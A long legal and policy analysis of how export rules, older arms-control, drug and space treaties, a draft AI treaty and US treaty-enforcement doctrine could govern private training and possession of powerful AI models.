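Legion would have faced a procedural obstacle because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. Plaintiffs can still argue that an agency violated the Constitution or acted wholly outside its powers, but courts seldom accept the second argument. If the case had gone ahead, the judge would probably have decided independently what "export" means in the Export Control Reform Act, because in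 2024 the Supreme Court ended deference to agencies on the meaning of statutes. The judge might still have given BIS some deference on its own regulations.

Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July, in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims. Anthropic was not a party to the lawsuit. No court has decided whether access to a model is an export, so Commerce could send another developer a similar letter, and that developer would have no ruling to rely on.

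### Why Americans lost access

The order did not apply to Americans, but they lost access to Fable 5 because Anthropic could not separate them from foreign users in time. It could have blocked only foreigners if it had already checked passports, or if the order had allowed two months to set up such checks. A developer with a few hundred business customers might have managed this in days. The relief of 26 June exempted whole organisations, so Anthropic did not have to check each of their employees.

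The nationality rule made the problem worse because a developer cannot tell from an internet address that someone in Chicago is a Canadian citizen. It can use addresses to block most users outside the United States, though some will disguise their location. So if treaty parties extended clause C to cover access from abroad, a developer could probably keep serving domestic customers. If they also copied the American deemed-export rule, the developer might have to shut down a model for everyone, as Anthropic did.

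The episode is therefore limited evidence about domestic control. It shows that a government can use national law to interrupt private access to a powerful model within hours. It does not establish a lawful or dependable way to restrict Americans' own use, and the order never required a licence to train a model or hold its weights in the United States. Because no international agreement was involved, the episode is also not evidence against scepticism about treaties.

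The government's influence extended beyond Anthropic. On 26 June, OpenAI announced that, at the administration's request, it would first release GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of government-approved partners. In *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, Gold quotes OpenAI as saying that such a process should not become "the long-term default". OpenAI was complying with a request rather than an order, but the order to Anthropic gave other developers a reason to take requests seriously.

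### The November 2026 rule on remote use of chips

In November 2026, Commerce again regulated remote access, this time with a published rule about chips. American rules already restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but some rented the same computing power from data centres in other countries. The rule, which took effect on 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows it provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or certain other countries. It also applies to companies whose ultimate parent is based there.

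The limit is a total of 12 million on BIS's measure of processing performance, across all the chips the restricted companies can use. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts this at roughly 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. It also equals about 760 of the older H100s, which would need about four years to perform 10^26 operations at the speed Scher and colleagues estimate. The rule therefore caps access well below the computing power a developer would need to reach the threshold in clause A within a few months.

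The rule can also apply to chips already delivered. If a data centre in Malaysia starts renting its chips to a Chinese company above the limit, BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer, for which the operator needs a licence. Centres that already provide such access have 90 days to get one, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Suppliers must find out how a data centre checks its customers. If the centre will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of the prohibited use. One exception covers computing power used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops.

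This rule has a firmer basis in export law than the June order, because a chip is plainly an item and the rule applies when someone ships it or changes its use abroad. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has authority for all of it. The bureau had previously advised that providing computing power was a service outside the regulations, and Congress had not passed the Remote Access Security Act. A court might uphold the conditions on new shipments but reject a requirement that a foreign data centre get a licence just to keep serving an existing customer.

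The rule gives the United States considerable influence over private companies abroad. A developer in Shanghai may lose the computing power it needs for training, and a data centre operator in Singapore may have to investigate who owns its customers, although neither China nor Singapore has agreed to any limit on AI. China's foreign ministry accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" and of interfering in China's trade with other countries.

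The rule does not restrict most private activity inside the United States. Moving chips from a warehouse in California to a data centre in Virginia is not an export, a re-export or an in-country transfer, so the new licence requirement would not normally apply, even if the centre rents computing power to a Chinese company. The rule also does not limit how much computing power an American developer may use to train its own model.

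## Treaties that regulate private conduct inside a country

Export regimes generally apply to a company only when it sends something abroad. Older treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons, drugs and spacecraft go further and oblige governments to control what people and companies make, keep and do at home. These treaties are the main evidence against the sceptic's second premise, and several proposals for an AI treaty borrow from them.

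### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in 1997 and has 193 parties. Article I forbids each party to develop, produce, acquire, keep or use chemical weapons. Article VII, as published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires each party to prohibit "natural and legal persons anywhere on its territory", including companies, from doing anything the convention forbids the state to do, and to make such acts a crime. The criminal law must also cover the party's citizens abroad, even in countries outside the convention.

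Many dangerous chemicals have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of some inks, can be turned into mustard gas in one reaction. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore counts a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and has a type and quantity that fit that purpose. *National Implementation Measures*, by VERTIC, a London organisation that helps governments draft laws to carry out the convention, explains that Article VI requires each party to ensure that people within its territory produce, keep and use toxic chemicals only for peaceful purposes.

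Governments need information from private industry to carry out this duty. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the convention, has a checklist for legislators that calls for laws requiring people and companies to report the relevant chemicals and facilities. The reporting threshold is lower for more dangerous chemicals. A plant must declare its production of phosgene, a First World War gas now used to make plastics, only if it makes more than 30 tonnes a year. For most chemicals in a more dangerous group, the threshold is one tonne. A laboratory that makes chemicals in the most dangerous group, which includes nerve agents, for research or medicine does not have to declare them if it makes less than 100 grams a year. International inspectors visit about 240 industrial sites in a normal year.

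The United States ratified the convention in April 1997, and Congress passed an implementing act in October 1998. Section 229 of Title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime for any person knowingly to develop, produce, acquire, own, possess or use a chemical weapon, though the Supreme Court read the offence narrowly in *Bond v. United States* (2014). The Commerce Department also requires chemical companies to file declarations and admit inspectors. The British Chemical Weapons Act 1996 requires a licence to possess the most dangerous chemicals even for a permitted purpose. According to the explanatory statement on Indian Kanoon, India's implementing bill made registration compulsory for anyone whose activities the convention covers.

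The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 contains a shorter version of the same duty. Article IV obliges each party to "prohibit and prevent" the development, production and retention of biological weapons within its territory. The article does not mention companies or criminal law, and no international body inspects laboratories. The United Kingdom passed its Biological Weapons Act in 1974, before it ratified the convention. The United States ratified in 1975 but did not make possessing a biological weapon a specific federal crime until 1990.

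That crime depended on the holder's purpose. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio microbiologist with links to a white-supremacist group, ordered plague bacteria by mail. Possessing them was not in itself a federal crime, and he pleaded guilty only to wire fraud. Congress responded by regulating transfers of dangerous germs in 1996, and in 2002 it required people to register before possessing them. A treaty that banned only AI models intended as weapons would leave a similar gap, because a developer could lawfully keep a model that was merely capable of helping an attacker.

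### Drugs

The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs (1961) covers drugs that have medical uses but are also in wide demand outside medicine. According to Boister's *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs*, it consolidated drug treaties from the previous half-century. Article 4 requires each party to limit the production, trade, use and possession of listed drugs to medical and scientific purposes. Article 29 requires parties to license private manufacturers. A company that makes morphine therefore needs a licence under a law that the treaty requires, even if it supplies only hospitals in its own country.

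Article 36 of the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs requires parties to punish intentional violations, including unlawful possession, but "subject to" each party's "constitutional limitations". In 2009 Argentina's Supreme Court held that the state could not punish adults for possessing small amounts of marijuana for private use. Because of the exception for constitutional limitations, Argentina could follow the ruling without breaching Article 36. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no such exception. It requires parties to act in accordance with their constitutional "processes", which covers how a state passes the required law but doesn't excuse the state from passing it.

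Some of the drug convention's other duties leave even more to each government's judgment. Under Article 2, in the text on the legal database AustLII, a party must ban possession and use of the most strictly controlled drugs, except for research, only if "in its opinion" a ban is the best way to protect public health. Article 22, in ECAD's *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, 1961*, sets the same condition for banning the cultivation of opium poppies, coca and cannabis. If an AI treaty included the words "in its opinion", a government that preferred to leave developers alone could conclude that a ban was not the best measure.

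Firm duties can also fail in practice. Canada legalised recreational cannabis in 2018 while still a party to the convention. The international board that monitors the drug treaties objected, but it had no power to restore the ban.

### Spacecraft and ozone

A treaty can require a state to supervise private activity instead of banning it. During negotiations over the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, the Soviet Union wanted to reserve space for governments, while the United States wanted to allow companies to operate there too. Article VI permits private activity but requires "authorization and continuing supervision" by a state. It makes each state internationally responsible for its companies' activities in space as well as its own.

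Swarm Technologies, an American start-up, tested this system in 2018 by launching four satellites on an Indian rocket after the Federal Communications Commission had refused to authorise them. The commission had refused because the satellites were so small that other operators might not be able to track them. Swarm later paid $900,000 to settle the commission's case, which relied on American communications law. The treaty itself did not provide for fining the company.

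Similar wording in an AI treaty would add to clause A a duty for governments to keep watching developers after licensing them. It would also make governments responsible to other states for what those developers did, arguably even if the governments had taken reasonable care. But Article VI sets no standard for authorisation, so a government that approved every launch after a brief review would be hard to accuse of a breach.

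The Montreal Protocol (1987) limits each country's total production and consumption of substances that damage the ozone layer, and the government decides how to apply the limit to companies. Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for AI because the US Congress amended the Clean Air Act after ratification to ban the substances. A treaty could likewise cap the total computing power that a country's developers use to train AI models. But a national cap would not prevent one company from using most of the allowance to train a single very powerful model.

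### Resolution 1540

The United Nations Security Council can impose domestic duties on states without each state's ratification, because every member has agreed in the UN Charter to carry out the Council's decisions. It used this power in Resolution 1540, adopted unanimously in April 2004. A few months earlier, investigators had exposed a network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan that had sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

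UN Security Council Resolution 1540 requires all states to "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" that prohibit any non-state actor from making, acquiring, possessing or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also account for and secure related materials within their territory. During the debate, several governments objected that the Council's fifteen members were legislating for the rest of the world.

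Resolution 1540 does not mention AI models, but its definition of "related materials" includes technology on a national control list that could be used to design or produce nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. If a state listed the weights of a model that could be used this way, it could arguably have a duty to make sure that companies kept them secure. The duty would apply only if the state chose to list the weights, and it would not cover a model that was dangerous for other reasons.

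A new Security Council resolution could copy clause A and bind every UN member at once. It would need nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, France or the United Kingdom. An American president could therefore accept an international duty to license developers without the votes of 67 senators, although carrying out that duty would still depend on domestic law.

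### How many states passed the required laws

Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention must inform the OPCW of the laws they pass to implement it, so national implementation is better documented than for most treaties. In 2003, six years after the convention entered into force, only about a third of the parties had laws covering all its main requirements. The OPCW then began a programme to help the others pass such laws. By the late 2010s, roughly 120 of 193 parties had them and about 35 had none.

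States were also slow at first to carry out Resolution 1540. In 2006, the Council's committee counted about 65 states with laws against the spread of these weapons, and in 2011 it counted about 140. Both counts include laws whether or not police and inspectors enforce them.

Many of the countries without chemical weapons laws have little chemical industry, so a count of those countries may overstate the problem. An AI treaty could probably work without laws in countries that lack large data centres. Delay in a country that has them is a bigger danger. The United States took eighteen months to pass its chemical weapons statute and fifteen years to pass its biological weapons statute, while leading AI developers release new models several times a year.

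### Duties placed directly on people

Clause B would place duties directly on people, which international law does mainly for the gravest crimes. The tribunal that tried Nazi leaders at Nuremberg held in 1946 that such crimes are "committed by men, not by abstract entities", and it punished individuals for them. The Genocide Convention of 1948 expressly covers private individuals, but it also requires states to pass laws with effective penalties.

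Companies seldom face such charges. When governments negotiated the statute of the International Criminal Court in 1998, France proposed giving the court power over companies. The proposal failed, partly because many national legal systems did not recognise corporate crime, and the court can try only human beings. In one exception, a UN-backed tribunal for Lebanon fined a newspaper company 6,000 euros for contempt in 2016 after the company published details about supposed witnesses.

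Scher and colleagues suggest in a footnote that states could explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. That would expose a researcher to prosecution, but not the company that paid for the work. The International Criminal Court would also be a weak forum for these prosecutions, because neither the United States nor China is a member.

Some commercial treaties address companies. A 1992 convention makes shipowners liable for oil pollution, and national courts apply it. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company may mine the deep seabed only under a contract with an international authority. This arrangement works partly because no state owns that seabed. Its limits became clear in 2025, when a Canadian company's American subsidiary applied for a mining permit from the United States, which never joined the convention.

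Governments have practical reasons to prefer clause A. It leaves them in control of their own companies, and they already have the police, courts and regulators that an international body would lack.

### Clause A and the second premise

Suppose a Texas company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, keeps the weights on its own servers and has no foreign customers. The Arms Trade Treaty and the export-control arrangements would not apply. Under clause A, the United States would have to require a licence to train the model and to keep the weights. The Chemical Weapons Convention already works the same way for a Texas chemical plant, so the sceptic's second premise is wrong about what international regimes can cover.

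The chemical convention bans weapons, but treaties can also control commercial products, which AI models usually are. The drug convention, for example, controls the domestic manufacture and possession of morphine. The premise is accurate only in the narrower sense that no treaty in force requires a licence to train or hold a powerful AI model. The Council of Europe's AI convention covers private conduct within a country but would not add such a requirement.

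Comparison with the older treaties also shows three gaps in clause A. First, it does not specify when a government must refuse a licence, so a party could license every applicant and still comply. The drug convention avoids this by limiting the purposes for which anyone may make or hold a drug. Second, clause A does not require criminal penalties, and a small fine might not deter a company with billions of dollars at stake. Third, it covers people in a party's jurisdiction but not clearly its citizens abroad. An American team could move to a country outside the treaty and train its model there. A rule on nationals like the chemical convention's would make this harder.

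### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

Scher and colleagues wrote their draft treaty at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that studies the risk of AI escaping human control. The November 2025 draft tries to prevent superintelligence by restricting the large training runs, chips and research that private developers need. Its main limits on training and chips are as follows.

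| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 operations | Advance report, approved methods only, and inspectors' consent |
| Training with more than 10^24 operations | Prohibited, unless the treaty's technical body grants an exemption, for example for medicine or self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 operations | Prohibited |
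| Owning chips with the combined power of up to 16 H100s | Allowed without monitoring |
| Owning a larger group of chips | Allowed only in a declared and monitored facility |

The limit on chips supports the limit on training, because someone with 16 unmonitored H100s would need about two years of continuous computation to reach 10^24 operations, even under optimistic assumptions. Owners of larger groups of chips would have to place them in declared facilities within 120 days after the treaty enters into force. They could keep the chips and use them for permitted work, such as running existing models, but the technical body would have to approve any move to another site. A university with a few dozen chips might have to send them to a monitored data centre and use them remotely.

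The draft's most unusual restrictions are on research. They cover work that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for spreading training across unmonitored sites, and better AI chips. Scher and colleagues call this regrettable but necessary. They cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take about a ninth as many in two years, so a limit on training alone would not be effective for long.

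Article IX turns these research rules into duties for residents. Each party would create or empower an agency to stay in contact with researchers in related fields and to impose penalties. Each party also "enacts or amends legal statutes as necessary" to allow those penalties. This explicit duty to pass penal laws covers only restricted research. The draft also requires parties not to permit training runs above the limits, but it lets each party decide the penalties. Extending Article IX to training would bring the draft closer to the chemical convention, which requires criminal laws against every activity it prohibits.

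The draft would not require a licence to hold model weights. Clause A is broader on this point, but also harder to enforce.

If a government failed to stop a company, other parties could take "Protective Actions" as a last resort, including cyber sabotage and military attacks on data centres. The chemical convention has no equivalent, and grave cases under it go to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. The prospect of an attack might persuade a government to regulate its developers, but might also make governments reluctant to sign. Under the draft, parties would agree not to treat such attacks as aggression, but states outside the treaty would not be bound by that agreement.

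### Other AI proposals

In the online magazine Persuasion in June 2026, Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI and co-wrote the 2023 proposal for a global compute cap, called for an international ban on superintelligence. Each member country would ensure that nobody developed it domestically, and could respond to projects elsewhere with export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation. This proposal also creates a duty to prohibit, but it sets no threshold, so a legislature would have to decide which training runs count as developing superintelligence before a company could know what was illegal.

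Other researchers would build the restriction into the chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews a proposed "Global Compute Pause Button", which would combine a registry of chips with hardware that stops after a set number of operations unless it has a licence. Such chips would restrict their owners without police visits, but domestic law would still have to make manufacturers install the hardware and stop owners from removing it. Ansari also found that on-chip hardware for measuring training has no working prototype and might take up to four years to develop and another four to spread widely enough.

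### Objections to the comparison

The same AI model can help a doctor and a terrorist, just as the same chemical can have both peaceful and harmful uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses this problem by looking at purpose and quantity. Purpose is a poor test for a general-purpose model, because its developer usually has an ordinary commercial purpose and cannot know what every later user will want. The AI proposals therefore rely mostly on quantity, measured by the number of computing operations used in training. This test is simpler to apply but also covers harmless models, so the institute's draft allows exemptions. Those exemptions would work only if officials could tell a narrow medical model from a general one.

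McBride and Thierer argue that treaties on weapons such as nuclear bombs had a clear goal, while people disagree, even within one country, about what makes an AI model "safe" or "aligned". A limit on computation avoids some of this dispute because parties can apply it without defining either word. They still have to choose the limit, and a government that considers the danger remote will want a much higher one than Scher and colleagues do.

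The drug convention shows that a treaty can survive such disagreement. In 2020, a UN commission voted 27 to 25 to remove cannabis from the convention's most strictly controlled group, after decades of argument over how harmful it is. An AI treaty could use a similar vote to change its limits. But the drug convention began with broad agreement that some drugs needed control. Finke has to assume comparable agreement about AI, with the parties seeing its risks as similar to those of nuclear war in the 1960s.

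Weights are also much easier to copy than weapons are to make. Inspectors can watch a chemical weapon burn, but a company that deletes its weights may still have a copy on another disk. A ban on possession can work badly when the item is small and many people want it. Despite drug laws, the UN estimates that roughly 300 million people use illicit drugs each year. Clause A's rule on holding weights would probably work much better against large companies, which have offices, auditors and money to lose, than against individuals with a downloaded copy.

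Supporters of a treaty reply that training is much easier to detect than copying. Miotti points out that one Taiwanese company makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, one Dutch company supplies the machines that make them, and large data centres are visible on satellite images. He also warns that better algorithms and smaller chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years. The argument is therefore strongest for new models that need large data centres and has little force for models that are already public.

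Another objection is that verification would expose trade secrets. Under the institute's draft, a company planning a run above 10^22 operations would have to show inspectors all its training code and data. The technical body could also demand copies of the model during training, and American and Chinese auditors might work inside selected companies. Scher and colleagues reply that the United States already stations two government inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant and requires inspectors to be present whenever slaughterhouses operate. But those inspectors work for the American government, not a foreign rival. The draft calls for supervised access and bars inspectors from taking data away, but an expert could still remember a valuable idea.

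Inspectors might also miss violations. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) concluded that most of the technical methods they examined needed years of research, although physical inspections could often replace them. One of the more promising methods would limit how fast data can move between groups of chips, which would hinder training but still allow the chips to run trained models for users. Scher and Thiergart still expected that it would be hard to detect a government secretly spreading a large training run across many small data centres. This worry is reasonable, because the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after joining the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention.

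Clause A poses an easier problem when a government is willing to enforce it. A regulator can check whether a company has exceeded its licence by demanding records, questioning employees and searching the building. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training from power use, network traffic and similar signals with 95 percent accuracy, although nobody has systematically tested it against operators trying to disguise their work. Regulators have not yet used such methods. The compute rules that Ansari examined in the European Union and the United States relied on figures reported by developers or cloud companies.

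## Self-execution: when a ratified treaty is law in domestic courts

A company that acts against a treaty its country has ratified may not have broken that country's law. In the United States, this depends largely on whether the treaty provision is self-executing, meaning that courts apply it without further legislation. The leading cases concern Spanish land grants and a death sentence in Texas, but their reasoning would also apply to a treaty provision on licensing AI developers.

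The Supremacy Clause, in Article VI of the US Constitution, makes treaties part of "the supreme Law of the Land", along with the Constitution and federal statutes. The framers wanted to stop states from violating treaties. The 1783 peace treaty with Britain had promised that British creditors could collect their debts, but several states obstructed them and the national government could not make the states comply. In *Ware v. Hylton* (1796), the Supreme Court enforced the treaty against a Virginia law that had let debtors pay the state instead. Read literally, the clause would let courts enforce every treaty this way.

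### The land-grant cases

The Supreme Court narrowed the clause in *Foster v. Neilson* (1829). According to *Foster v. Neilson*, a supplement to Gillman, Graber and Whittington's constitutional law textbook, the case arose from a dispute between the United States and Spain over the boundaries of the Louisiana Purchase. Spain had granted land in the disputed area to private owners. The English text of an 1819 treaty that settled the border provided that Spanish grants "shall be ratified and confirmed" to the people in possession.

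Two men who claimed land under one of these grants sued the occupant. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that a treaty is equivalent to a statute when it operates by itself, but that this article was worded as a contract. It was a promise to confirm the grants later, which was a task for Congress. Congress had not confirmed this one, so the claimants lost.

Four years later, the Supreme Court considered the same article again in *United States v. Percheman* (1833). Juan Percheman claimed 2,000 acres in East Florida that the Spanish governor had granted him in 1815. This time the judges had the Spanish text, which was as authoritative as the English. They translated it as saying that the grants "shall remain ratified and confirmed". On that reading the treaty itself confirmed the grants, so Percheman kept his land without an act of Congress.

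The court changed its interpretation of the article but kept the distinction between the two kinds of treaty provision. In *Garcia v. Lee* (1838), it treated the rest of *Foster* as still valid and refused to extend *Percheman* to grants in Louisiana. An AI treaty with equally authoritative English and Chinese texts could raise the same difficulty if one version required governments to prohibit training and the other prohibited it directly.

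### *Medellín v. Texas*

The Supreme Court's longest discussion of self-execution is in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). A Texas court had sentenced José Ernesto Medellín, a Mexican citizen, to death for his part in the 1993 murder of two teenage girls in Houston. The Vienna Convention on Consular Relations required the police to tell him that he could have the Mexican consulate notified of his arrest, but they never did.

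In the 2004 Avena case, the International Court of Justice held that Medellín and fifty other Mexicans were entitled to a review of their convictions and sentences, even if they had raised the issue too late under state rules. President George W. Bush then issued a memorandum saying that the United States would comply by having state courts give effect to the judgment, but Texas refused.

The Supreme Court held by six votes to three that neither the judgment nor the memorandum bound Texas. Under the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions in cases to which it is a party. Chief Justice John Roberts read this as a commitment by governments to take future action, and noted that the provision does not say the United States "shall" or "must" comply. The Charter's only remedy for non-compliance is an appeal to the Security Council, where the United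 States has a veto. Roberts reasoned that the United States would have nothing to veto if American courts had to enforce every judgment automatically.

The memorandum failed because only Congress can turn a non-self-executing treaty into domestic law. A president therefore could not ratify a treaty containing clause A and then order developers to obey it as if it were a statute.

### What courts look for

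American courts start with a treaty's wording but do not require a set formula. The word "shall" is not enough, since the English text in *Foster* used it too. Whom the provision addresses matters more. Mulligan cites a 2021 federal appeals court decision that a provision directing that domestic courts "shall" enforce arbitration agreements was self-executing.

The Senate can often settle the question when it approves a treaty. In 1992, it declared that the main articles of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights were not self-executing, and the Supreme Court relied on that declaration in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004). Since *Medellín*, the executive branch and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee have taken care to state in advance whether a treaty needs new legislation. Most multilateral treaties the United States now joins depend on existing or new statutes. Senators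 who wanted an AI treaty but did not want it to bind developers directly could add a one-sentence declaration that it is not self-executing.

Some scholars object that the Constitution makes treaties law and gives the Senate no power to decide otherwise. Carlos Vázquez, a leading defender of self-execution, argues that the Supremacy Clause creates a presumption that courts should apply ratified treaties. John Yoo argues for the opposite presumption, because the Constitution gives legislative power to both houses of Congress and treaties bypass the House. The American Law Institute, whose restatements of the law influence judges, leaned towards self-execution in its 1987 restatement but found no general presumption either way in its 2018 edition.

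Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting in *Medellín*, thought it was a mistake to search a treaty's text for an answer to whether it was self-executing. Countries with different constitutions negotiate treaties together, so the text seldom says how each country should apply it. Breyer would have weighed several factors, including the subject of the provision and whether judges were well placed to enforce it. Roberts replied that senators could never be sure what they were voting for under that approach.

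Sloss (2012), in *Executing Foster v. Neilson*, also rejects searching for the treaty makers' intent about domestic enforcement, calling that intent "fictitious". He would have courts first decide what the treaty requires of the United States, then use the Constitution and statutes to determine which American institution has the authority to do it. An advantage of this method is that courts interpret the treaty only on matters its negotiators probably discussed. For clause A, courts would quickly find that Congress has the authority. The scholars' disagreement matters more for clause B, which addresses developers directly.

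### Three questions about enforcement

Even if a treaty provision is domestic law, it may be of little use in a lawsuit. Lawyers often treat three questions as one: whether the provision is domestic law, whether a private party can sue on it, and whether the government can enforce it against a private party.

A self-executing treaty does not necessarily give anyone a right to sue. The Supreme Court noted in *Medellín* that international agreements generally do not create private rights or a right to bring a case, even when they directly benefit private people. There are exceptions, such as *Kolovrat v. Oregon* (1961), in which the Court let Yugoslav relatives inherit property in Oregon under an 1881 treaty, although state law had excluded them.

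Individuals can also use a treaty as a defence. In *United States v. Rauscher* (1886), Britain had extradited a ship's officer to face a murder charge, and American prosecutors then tried him for a lesser offence. The Supreme Court held that the extradition treaty did not allow this. Mulligan says some scholars think defendants should be able to rely even on non-self-executing provisions, because a defendant does not need a right to sue.

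Percheman, the Yugoslav heirs and the ship's officer all used a treaty against a government. Governments, by contrast, would mostly want to use an AI treaty against developers. To do that, a government needs an agency with authority to act, a procedure and a penalty. A treaty that only prohibits conduct by developers provides none of these.

### Crimes and public money

A treaty alone is generally not enough to send anyone to prison in the United States. In *United States v. Hudson and Goodwin* (1812), the Supreme Court held that federal courts can punish only crimes that Congress has defined. Mulligan cites appeals court decisions from 1979 and 1980 that suggest the same limit applies to treaties. Under this rule, both houses of Congress must agree before conduct becomes a federal crime. The rule also has a practical basis, since treaties rarely specify a sentence.

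Treaty provisions that require spending also need an act of Congress. The Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only through "Appropriations made by Law", which courts take to mean a statute. One federal court wrote in 1925 that treaties were "ineffective to draw a dollar from the treasury". In 1796, the House of Representatives debated whether it had to fund the Jay Treaty with Britain. Alexander Hamilton argued that it did, while James Madison argued that the House had to exercise its own judgment. The House approved the money by 51 to 48, but whether it must fund ratified treaties remains unsettled.

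The Supreme Court has not ruled directly on whether a treaty can create a crime or authorise spending, and some commentators doubt that any subject is entirely closed to self-executing treaties. But a licensing system for AI would need inspectors, technical staff and computers for testing models. Congress could make clause B almost ineffective by refusing to pay for them, even if courts treated the clause as law.

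### Conflicts with federal statutes

If a self-executing treaty conflicts with a federal statute, American courts apply whichever came later. In *Whitney v. Robertson* (1888), sugar importers relied on a treaty with the Dominican Republic to avoid paying duty, but lost because Congress had imposed the duty after the treaty.

In *Cook v. United States* (1933), a treaty prevailed over an earlier statute. During Prohibition, the Coast Guard boarded a British boat, the Mazel Tov, about 11.5 miles off Massachusetts and found alcohol. A 1922 statute allowed officers to board vessels up to 12 miles from the coast. A 1924 treaty allowed them to board British vessels only within an hour's sailing of the coast, which for this boat was about ten miles. The Supreme Court applied the treaty and rejected the penalty against the boat's master.

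Under this later-in-time rule, a self-executing clause B would override earlier federal statutes that conflicted with it, but Congress could later exempt American developers by passing an ordinary statute. The other parties could still accuse the United States of breaching the treaty, because the rule determines only which law American courts apply.

Courts try to interpret statutes so that they don't conflict with international law. This practice takes its name from *Murray v. The Schooner Charming Betsy* (1804). During a naval conflict with France, Congress had banned trade between Americans and French territory, and an American captain seized a schooner that he thought was breaking the ban. Its owner had been born in Connecticut but had become a Danish subject. Chief Justice Marshall concluded that the ban did not cover him, because a court should not interpret a statute to violate international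 law if another reading is possible.

The Charming Betsy canon could matter if Congress passed an unclear licensing law to carry out clause A. If the statute required a licence for "training" but did not say whether this included further training of an existing model, a judge could choose the reading that kept the United States in compliance with the treaty. If the developer faced prison, its lawyers would argue that courts should resolve doubts about criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. The canon would not help if Congress had passed no relevant statute.

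### When a treaty body changes the threshold

An AI treaty would probably let its parties or a technical body revise the training threshold without negotiating a new treaty, but American companies might not have to follow the revision. The main authority on this point is *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), decided by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C.

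The case concerned methyl bromide, a soil pesticide that damages the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol, developed countries had to stop producing and consuming it by 2005, except for "critical uses" that the parties agreed on. In 2004, the parties approved 8,942 tonnes of critical uses for the United States, with up to 7,659 tonnes to come from new production and consumption and the rest from existing stocks. They also said that governments should take available stocks into account when authorising use.

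The Environmental Protection Agency allowed the full 7,659 tonnes and also let farmers without an approved critical use draw on the stocks. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argued that this violated the parties' decisions. The Clean Air Act let the agency grant exemptions only "to the extent consistent with the Montreal Protocol", so the group said the agency had also broken American law.

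The D.C. Circuit ruled that the parties' decisions were not law that American courts could enforce. If they were, Congress would have given lawmaking power to an international body, or allowed changes to a treaty without the Senate's approval. The court avoided this constitutional problem by treating the decisions as political commitments. It reasoned that if the United States made a treaty with France and Germany to save fuel, and the parties later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, nobody would say that the agreement had changed American law.

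Congress treated "adjustments" to the Montreal Protocol differently. The parties can use them to tighten their obligations without a new ratification, and the Clean Air Act defines the protocol to include them. Both sides in the case agreed that the 2004 decisions were not adjustments. In his concurrence, Judge Harry Edwards stressed how limited the ruling was. He wrote that the decisions filled gaps in the treaty and did not interpret its words, and he left open whether American courts must follow an international tribunal's judgment when the United States has agreed to accept it.

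Suppose Congress passed a licensing law with a threshold of 10^26 operations, and the treaty body later lowered the treaty's threshold to 10^25. A Texas company could still train a model with 5 × 10^25 operations without a licence until American law changed. If the treaty made the body's decisions binding, the United States would be in breach in the meantime. Similarly, the emergency changes in the draft by Scher and colleagues, which are meant to take effect immediately, would not bind an American company unless Congress had provided for them in advance.

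Congress could make the statute follow future changes automatically, as it did with adjustments to the Montreal Protocol. A developer could then argue that Congress had unlawfully handed its power to a foreign body, a question the D.C. Circuit did not decide. Congress could more safely let an American agency set the threshold and require it to consider the treaty body's decisions. That would take longer, because agencies usually have to consult the public before changing a rule.

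### Clauses A, B and C in an American court

The three model clauses would probably have the following effects if the United States ratified them and Congress passed no new legislation.

| Question | Clause A | Clause B | Clause C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the clause domestic law? | Almost certainly not | Possibly, unless the Senate declares otherwise | Probably not |
| Can a private party sue on it? | No | Probably not | Probably not |
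| Can the government enforce it against a developer? | Only under an existing statute | Perhaps by a court order, but not by prosecution | Only under an existing statute, such as export law |

Clause A resembles the promise in *Foster*, since it requires each party to prohibit something but does not itself prohibit it. Its use of "shall" would not change this, because the duty falls on the government.

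Clause B is closer to *Percheman*. It says that "no person shall train" a large model without a licence, which reads like a rule already in effect. But nobody could issue a licence until Congress created a licensing office, so the clause, applied literally, would ban all such training and make it unlawful for developers to keep the models they already had. A judge could reasonably conclude that the parties had not intended this and had expected legislation to come first.

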